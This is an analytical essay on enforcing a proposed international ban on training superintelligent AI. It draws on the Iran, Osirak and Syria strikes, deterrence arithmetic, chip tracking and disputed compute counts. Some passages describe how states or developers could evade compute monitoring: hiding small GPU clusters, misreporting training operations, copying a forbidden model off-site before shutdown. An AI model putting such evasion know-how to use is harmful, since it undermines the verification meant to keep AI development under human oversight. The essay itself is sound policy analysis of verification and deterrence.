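A ceasefire began in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Grossi believed the memorandum would let his inspectors back in, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that week that there were no such plans. Fighting resumed on 8 July. Abdalla's *Trump says US will keep talking to Iran but ceasefire is over* (2026) reported that Trump then declared the ceasefire over while promising to keep talking.

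In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called this largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. By November Grossi was proposing gradual steps towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that IAEA inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

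For the rest, the agency relies largely on satellite pictures. In early 2026 these showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. The IAEA can't tell whether Iran has stopped enriching or how many centrifuges it has. It doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is, because it had to cancel its first visit when the bombing started.

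The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, and Iranian officials say that enrichment has stopped. But the 60% uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Iran's security chief insists that it will not leave the country under any deal (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). So the attackers greatly reduced Iran's capacity to produce, but lost track of what it had already produced. They were only partly to blame for losing track, since Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021.

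Under a compute ban, the trained model would correspond to the uranium, and its owner could protect it from an attack even more easily.

### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq down?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up. Supporters of the raid argue that the reactor could have given Saddam Hussein plutonium for a bomb during the 1980s, and that without the raid the 1991 coalition might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq.

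Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who used Iraqi sources, disagreed in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the raid Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision or much organization. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid Saddam released his best nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work enriching uranium in secret. By some Iraqi accounts the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

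IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings and reported nothing wrong. They learned the size of the secret effort only after the 1991 Gulf War, when most estimates put Iraq one to three years from a bomb. The raid therefore stopped one effort but pushed Iraq into another that outsiders couldn't see. How much it delayed or sped up Iraq's progress depends on whether Saddam would have committed himself to a bomb anyway. He might well have, given his war with Iran and his hostility to Israel.

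The Osirak strike is better evidence about strikes than about announcing them in advance, because Israel had published no red line for the reactor. The same is true of Israel's more successful raid in September 2007 on a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel said nothing about the raid for more than ten years. Its officials reasoned that Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate if he could pretend nothing much had happened. He did pretend, and as far as anyone knows he never rebuilt the reactor. Article XII would forbid such silence because it requires the attacker to publish a statement once security permits.

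Data centres are easier to replace than the Syrian reactor, which was a single foreign-supplied building. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back one year, and destroying 90% sets it back a little over three. The delay would be shorter if the government then seized the surviving chips from other companies and gave them to its leading laboratory.

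### Finishing before the response arrives

The threat of later punishment works only if the violator can still be punished later. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage may think it could then ignore sanctions and perhaps shoot down bombers. Only the threat of a response before it finishes building superintelligence would deter such a government.

Developers of a secret project can reduce the chance that a strike stops them by hurrying. Suppose that the project takes ten months, that monitors have a 10% chance of discovering it in any month, and that the coalition needs three months to organize a strike. The coalition can then strike in time only if monitors discover the project in the first seven months, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. If the developers skip their safety tests and finish in six months, monitors must discover the project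 in the first three months, and the probability falls to 27%. A published threat of air strikes therefore gives developers a reason to skip these tests, and doing so would produce a superintelligence that had not been tested for safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which the danger of a catastrophe doesn't slow two states that are already racing, because a state that waits gains nothing and still suffers any catastrophe.

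A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100, each state loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 50% whoever deploys first. A state that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100, while a state that lets its rival go first can expect −150. Each therefore prefers to go first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If each state would lose 3,000 instead, the figures become −1,450 and −1,500. Going first is still better by 50, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases.

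All this assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. If the rival can be trusted to wait, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −100, so neither side deploys. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of states deciding whether to start a race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from losing control of the AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

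A working ban would keep states in the situation that Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe. The discovery of a large secret project could move them into the other situation within a day, and both governments might then decide that it was too late to hold back. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that verifying AI research slows a race early on but causes instability near the end, when a state may be close enough to break out.

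A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys does not cancel out, so it can deter. But in the full model, the penalty has to be as large as twice the loss from the catastrophe to remove every case in which a state deploys against its own expected interest. No air strike on a data centre would impose a penalty close to that size. The model's other remedy is to share the winnings, so that the state that comes second also gains something.

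The threatened state might also attack first. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate, either by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by making a perfect missile defence possible. Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of it could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* adds that preventive war is most plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others, and it is hard to see how any state could make that promise credible.

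Iran did not attack first in either war, despite twenty years of threats against it. This is somewhat reassuring, but Iran was much weaker than its enemies and could not have won a war with partly enriched uranium. Leaders who believed they were three months from superintelligence would have more to gain from a desperate act.

### An excuse for other wars

Governments can invoke a permission to use force after its original purpose has been met. In 1990 the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary means" to remove Iraq from Kuwait. Twelve years after Iraq left, the American and British governments justified their invasion of Iraq by arguing that this authority had revived because Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. France and Russia, which had voted for the ceasefire terms or the resolutions that followed, did not accept this reading.

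Article XII could be used in the same way, since any party may act on evidence that it finds credible. Unlike the 1990 resolution, it forbids using a strike to change a regime or take territory, so an invasion would be hard to justify under it. But it would not stop a government from bombing a rival's best computing centre and calling the site a suspected ASI project.

A finding by inspectors can become an excuse for an attack even if it doesn't authorize one. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was not complying with its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next morning. Israel had made its plans long before the resolution, but Iran has since treated the agency's reports as part of the campaign against it. A state that thinks inspectors are gathering information for a foreign attack will not want them in its data centres.

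These wrongful attacks can determine whether naming force makes war more or less likely. Suppose that without a named threat there is a 20% chance that a state will break the ban, a 50% chance that someone attacks it if it does, and a 1% chance that someone attacks it if it doesn't. The total risk of an attack is 10.8%. Now suppose that naming force halves the chance of a violation to 10% and raises the chance of an attack on a violator to 80%. If the risk to a complying state stays at 1%, the total falls to 8.9%. If that risk rises to 5%, because the clause gives the state's enemies an excuse to attack, the total rises to 12.5%.

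### The promise not to retaliate

Under MIRI's draft, only the parties promise not to retaliate for "measured" Protective Actions. A non-party whose data centre was bombed would keep all its existing rights, including the right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which the draft also relies on to justify the attack.

The clause could still isolate the target. A 1961 treaty commits China to help North Korea if anyone attacks it. If China joined the ban and North Korea didn't, China would have promised North Korea military aid and promised the coalition that it wouldn't retaliate. North Korea couldn't be sure which promise China would keep, and that doubt might make it more cautious. The same doubt might also make an attack on North Korea look less risky than it was.

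The clause does almost nothing to restrain a violator with nuclear weapons. Even if the violator signed the agreement, it has already broken its promise not to build superintelligence, so nobody can rely on its promise not to shoot back. It might still hold back if it fears a nuclear war and believes the attackers want only its chips.

Iran's behaviour suggests that this belief matters. After the American strikes of June 2025, which hit three nuclear sites, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, killed no one, and accepted a ceasefire the next day. After the attack of February 2026, which killed its supreme leader, it fought a regional war. Iran had other reasons to respond differently the second time, including that it had already been attacked once. Even so, the contrast supports Article XII's limits on what an attacker may do more strongly than it supports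 the article's ban on reprisals.

### Why assurance matters as much as the threat

In the earlier formula that includes assurance, dq must exceed (G + aL)/(G + L), where *a* is the chance of suffering the loss despite complying. Any increase in *a* raises that threshold by L/(G + L) times as much. When the loss is four times the gain, cutting *a* by ten percentage points lowers the threshold by eight points, which helps almost as much as making the response ten points more likely. When the loss is nineteen times the gain, the same cut lowers the threshold by 9.5 points. Assurance therefore matters more as the threat becomes more severe. A coalition that moves from threatening sanctions to threatening air strikes without reassuring states that comply can lose much of what it hoped to gain. With the loss at nineteen times the gain, a 30% chance of undeserved attack raises the threshold from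 5% to 33.5%.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, complained that "aggression followed diplomacy" and accused the United States of breaking the Islamabad memorandum within three weeks. He argued that no country can open its sites to inspectors while others are still threatening to bomb them. Western governments answer that nothing technical prevents inspections and that Iran is stonewalling. They may be right, and Iran certainly kept things from inspectors long before anyone bombed it. But the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 both came during talks, so Iran has little reason to think that cooperation will protect it.

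As a modest reassurance, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, through several crises and some fighting. The parties to a compute ban could likewise exchange lists of declared data centres and promise not to attack a listed site while inspectors had full access to it. Owners would then have a strong reason to declare their chips and let inspectors in, because the promise would not protect undeclared sites.

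Under the promise, if inspectors found a forbidden model at a listed site, the coalition would have to ask the owner to shut it down before attacking, which would give someone time to copy the model and take it away. To prevent this, the inspectors would need the power to cut the site's outside connections and switch off its chips as soon as they found a violation.

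## Four wordings of one compute ban compared

The four compute ban clauses below are invented examples, but the exact ones use the limits in MIRI's draft.

| Limit | Response | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Named | No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations or keep more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site. If anyone does, the parties will destroy the chips by air strike. |
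| Exact | Open | No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations or keep more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site. If anyone does, the parties will take appropriate measures. |
| Vague | Named | No one may develop AI that endangers humanity. If anyone does, the parties will destroy the chips by air strike. |
| Vague | Open | No one may develop AI that endangers humanity. If anyone does, the parties will take appropriate measures. |

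Drafters who wanted to name a response could also pick something milder than an air strike, such as seizing the chips or imposing sanctions.

### How likely the response has to seem

Suppose a ruler would gain 100 units from a forbidden project (G), and monitors have an 80% chance of discovering it (d). All the numbers in this comparison are invented. An air strike would stop the project, and he would lose another 150 units. By the earlier formula, deterring him requires dq above 100/250, or 0.4, so he must think a discovery has more than a 50% chance of leading to the strike. Seizing the chips would also stop the project, but he would lose only another 60, so q must exceed about 0.78. Sanctions that took 60 units from him but left the project running would never deter him, because he would still be 40 ahead even if they were certain.

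A harsher response therefore doesn't have to seem as likely to deter the ruler, but naming one may make him doubt the threat. If he thinks a seizure is 85% likely, he loses 8.8 on average by violating the ban, so he complies. If the coalition names an air strike instead and he thinks it is 60% likely, he loses 20 on average, so the harsher threat works better. But if he thinks the strike is only 40% likely, he gains 20 on average and violates the ban. With these losses, the air strike deters him more only if it seems more than 64% as likely as the seizure would.

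If the clause promises only "appropriate measures", the ruler has to guess how the coalition will respond. Suppose he thinks discovery has a 20% chance of leading to an air strike, a 40% chance of a seizure, a 20% chance of sanctions and a 20% chance of nothing. Violating the ban would then leave him 0.8 worse off on average, so he narrowly decides against it. If he instead thinks the air strike is 10% likely and sanctions 30% likely, he expects to gain 14.4 and goes ahead. Whether he violates the ban therefore depends on a small difference in his guess, which the coalition can't observe.

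A vague limit makes deterrence harder. Suppose d falls to 0.6 because inspectors don't know what to count, and a ruler who complies runs a 10% risk of suffering the response by mistake. The named air strike then deters only if q exceeds about 0.77, and a named seizure can't deter at all, because q would have to exceed 1. If the response is open too, a ruler who makes the first set of guesses above gains about 24 on average by violating. But a vague limit can cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, which an exact limit would miss.

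### Two hundred hidden chips

If a small country outside the agreement secretly gathered 200 H100-equivalents, monitors would have much less than an 80% chance of finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree with Scher and colleagues that sites much smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents are hard to find. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling equipment looks like the units on many ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

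Two containers could therefore hold the whole cluster. If d is 0.2, none of the four clauses deters. Even if an air strike were certain (q = 1), dq would be only 0.2, and it needs to exceed 0.4.

The coalition would gain more from tracking chips than from rewording its threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from production through resale. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, since few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. A ban might therefore deter a ruler who still had to buy his 200 chips, but probably not one who already owned them.

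If monitors found the cluster, the exact chip limit would help, because the coalition wouldn't have to prove what the chips were for. MIRI's draft applies this to outsiders too, since Article I denies non-parties unsupervised access to AI chips that could lead to ASI. But few rulers would expect an air strike over $6 million of hardware. The coalition also couldn't threaten to cut off chips it already refused to sell. It could still offer the country membership and supervised access to chips in return for declaring the cluster.

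### A nuclear-armed state that builds openly

When a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement builds in the open, d is 1, and the threat of an air strike deters if q exceeds 0.4. But the country's leaders know that a strike could start a nuclear war. If they think a strike is 10% likely, writing the threat into a treaty probably won't persuade them that it is 40% likely. Seizing the chips would take an invasion. Sanctions are easier to believe, but they deter only if they would cost the country more than the project is worth.

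*The Closing Window* (2026) is more hopeful. It accepts that leaders might refuse to commit to using force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. This seems right for sanctions, but it is less convincing for air strikes on a nuclear power, because halting one's own training runs costs money, whereas a nuclear war could destroy whole cities.

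The UN Security Council made both a specific and a vague threat against North Korea in a December 2017 resolution. It committed to restricting petroleum exports further if North Korea launched a missile capable of intercontinental range, according to Fox 29's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea*. It also promised further "significant measures" after another nuclear test or launch, UN News reported in *Security Council further tightens sanctions against DPR Korea*.

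North Korea resumed launching intercontinental missiles in early 2022, after a pause of more than four years. The threat may have contributed to the pause, though Kim Jong Un was also negotiating with Trump for part of that time. In May the United States proposed new sanctions and reminded the Council that it had "committed to respond to exactly this type of escalation". Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Naming the response made the Council's failure easier to see but didn't prevent it, because the response still needed a vote. If each member had promised to cut its own exports automatically, no vote would have been needed.

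Against a nuclear-armed state, the coalition might do better to name a response that slows the project. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. If a response costs the violator L and also removes a share k of its gain, it deters when:

dq > G/(kG + L)

Setting k to 1 gives the earlier formula for a response that stops the project, and setting it to 0 gives the one for pure punishment. Suppose cutting off chips imposes a loss of 60 on the violator and removes half its gain. With d at 1, q must exceed 0.91. That is a high threshold, but a chip cut-off carries little risk of war, so the violator might well believe it would happen. A cut-off would do little to a country that had a large stockpile or made its own advanced chips.

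### A disputed count

Finally, suppose a party to the agreement completes a training run of 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit, and blames an accounting error. It could be telling the truth. Much of the arithmetic in AI is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Some researchers count this as one operation and others as two, as *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) explains. A developer who counted it as one would think the run had stopped at 10^24. The MIRI draft's definition of an operation doesn't specify which count to use, although its formula for chip speed counts two.

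Software can also miscount. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a training job whose software reported that its 288 chips were running at 54% of peak speed. Counters built into the chips showed 26%. The software had used a formula that didn't fit the model's design. An error of that size would turn a legal run of 0.94 × 10^24 operations into a reported 2 × 10^24. Outsiders can't easily settle a dispute over the count. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an older survey of published models, describes most of its estimates as probably accurate only within a factor of about two.

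A cheat could use the same excuse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to run finished models while the whole site is training a new one.

The clause that names an air strike works badly here. Read literally, it requires the coalition to bomb a member over what may be a bookkeeping mistake. The coalition almost certainly wouldn't, and other governments would then doubt its threat in more serious cases. Under either vague limit, nobody could say whether the run had broken a rule. The exact limit with an open response works best of the four because the coalition can choose a small penalty. That may be enough, since a model trained with twice the permitted operations is only somewhat better. If the gain is 10, and the coalition makes the developer delete the model and pay a penalty worth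 20, dq only has to exceed a third for the threat to deter.

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for this kind of dispute over the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, since neither could predict exactly how powerful a test would be. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations but could lead to consultations, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They never defined "slight", which gave the treaty's exact limit a deliberately vague margin for error. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft instructed the American ambassador in 1976 not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach.

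The margin did not prevent the later accusations against the Soviet Union. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft recalls that scientists couldn't refute them because the seismic data could support estimates above or below the limit. Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, says he still doesn't know whether the Soviets exceeded the limit. The two governments eventually solved the problem by measuring large explosions at each other's test sites.

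A margin for error would work less well for computing. Honest mistakes can be as large as a factor of two, so a margin that covered them all would double the limit, and developers would plan to use it. Scowcroft's memorandum also said that the United States would keep designing tests for yields of up to 150 kilotons, although some of those were bound to come out higher. It would be better to define an operation precisely and let inspectors read the chips' own counters. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues found that the counters were accurate to within two percentage points after a correction. Scher and colleagues would already require a party that discovers a run over the limit to report it, halt it and wait for approval to resume, which would be a small burden for an honest developer.

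### A mixed clause

A fifth version could combine an exact limit with a partly open response:

> No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations or keep more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site. Within seven days of a confirmed violation, the parties will stop supplying the violator with chips and cloud computing until it seals the chips involved and deletes the model. If it refuses for 30 days, the parties may take further measures. All measures end when inspectors confirm that it has complied.

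Diplomats would tell the violator privately what the further measures were likely to be. Keeping this private would do little to reduce the threat's credibility if leaders judge private threats as the survey respondents did.

The early steps are believable because the parties could take them now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules, but chips with built-in limits on networking don't yet exist. Gekker and colleagues recommend an American strategy that would likewise include credible commitments to specific responses such as sanctions.

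The clause doesn't name the later steps, but they give a violator a reason to stop once the coalition has caught it. Because d is then 1, an air strike has to seem only 40% likely, instead of 50%, to make giving up the better choice. The promise to end all measures matters just as much. If a ruler thinks persisting carries a 50% chance of a strike, he expects to lose 25 on average by persisting. If he gives up and the coalition keeps its word, he loses only what he gave up. But if he thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that it will bomb him anyway, he does better to persist.

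If the early steps are too mild, however, he can still gain on average by breaking the ban and giving up if caught. Suppose he is 95% sure that discovery would lead to those steps. If he would lose 20 from them, his average gain from breaking the ban is 8.8. The loss has to be more than about 32 to deter him.

For the hidden cluster, where d is 0.2, his loss from the early steps would have to exceed 420, so the mixed clause fails too. It also fails against a nuclear-armed state that doubts the coalition would bomb it, unless the loss of chips slows the project enough. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations before the 30-day deadline passed. The coalition would therefore need a much shorter deadline for large sites, which would leave less time to correct mistakes.

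| Clause | Basic example | 200 hidden chips | Nuclear-armed state | Disputed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit, named air strike | Deters if q exceeds 0.5 | Fails | Probably fails | Too harsh to carry out |
| Exact limit, open response | Barely deters | Fails | Probably fails | Allows a small penalty |
| Vague limit, named air strike | Deters if q exceeds 0.77 | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear whether the run is illegal |
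| Vague limit, open response | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear whether the run is illegal |
| Mixed clause | Deters if the early steps cost more than 32 | Fails | Works only if losing chips slows the project enough | Names a modest penalty and how to end it |

In the basic example, the results for the exact limits and the mixed clause depend most on how likely the ruler thinks each response is. The results for the vague limits depend on the assumption that vagueness lowers d and leads to mistaken attacks. The failures over hidden chips depend on d. If chip tracking raised d to 0.8, that column would match the basic example. The result for the nuclear-armed state depends most on the assumption that its leaders value the project more than sanctions could cost them. If they valued it at 50 instead of 100, sanctions costing 60 would deter them once q exceeded 0.83. The result for the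 disputed count depends most on whether inspectors can read the chips' own records. If they can't, even a modest penalty might fall on an honest developer.
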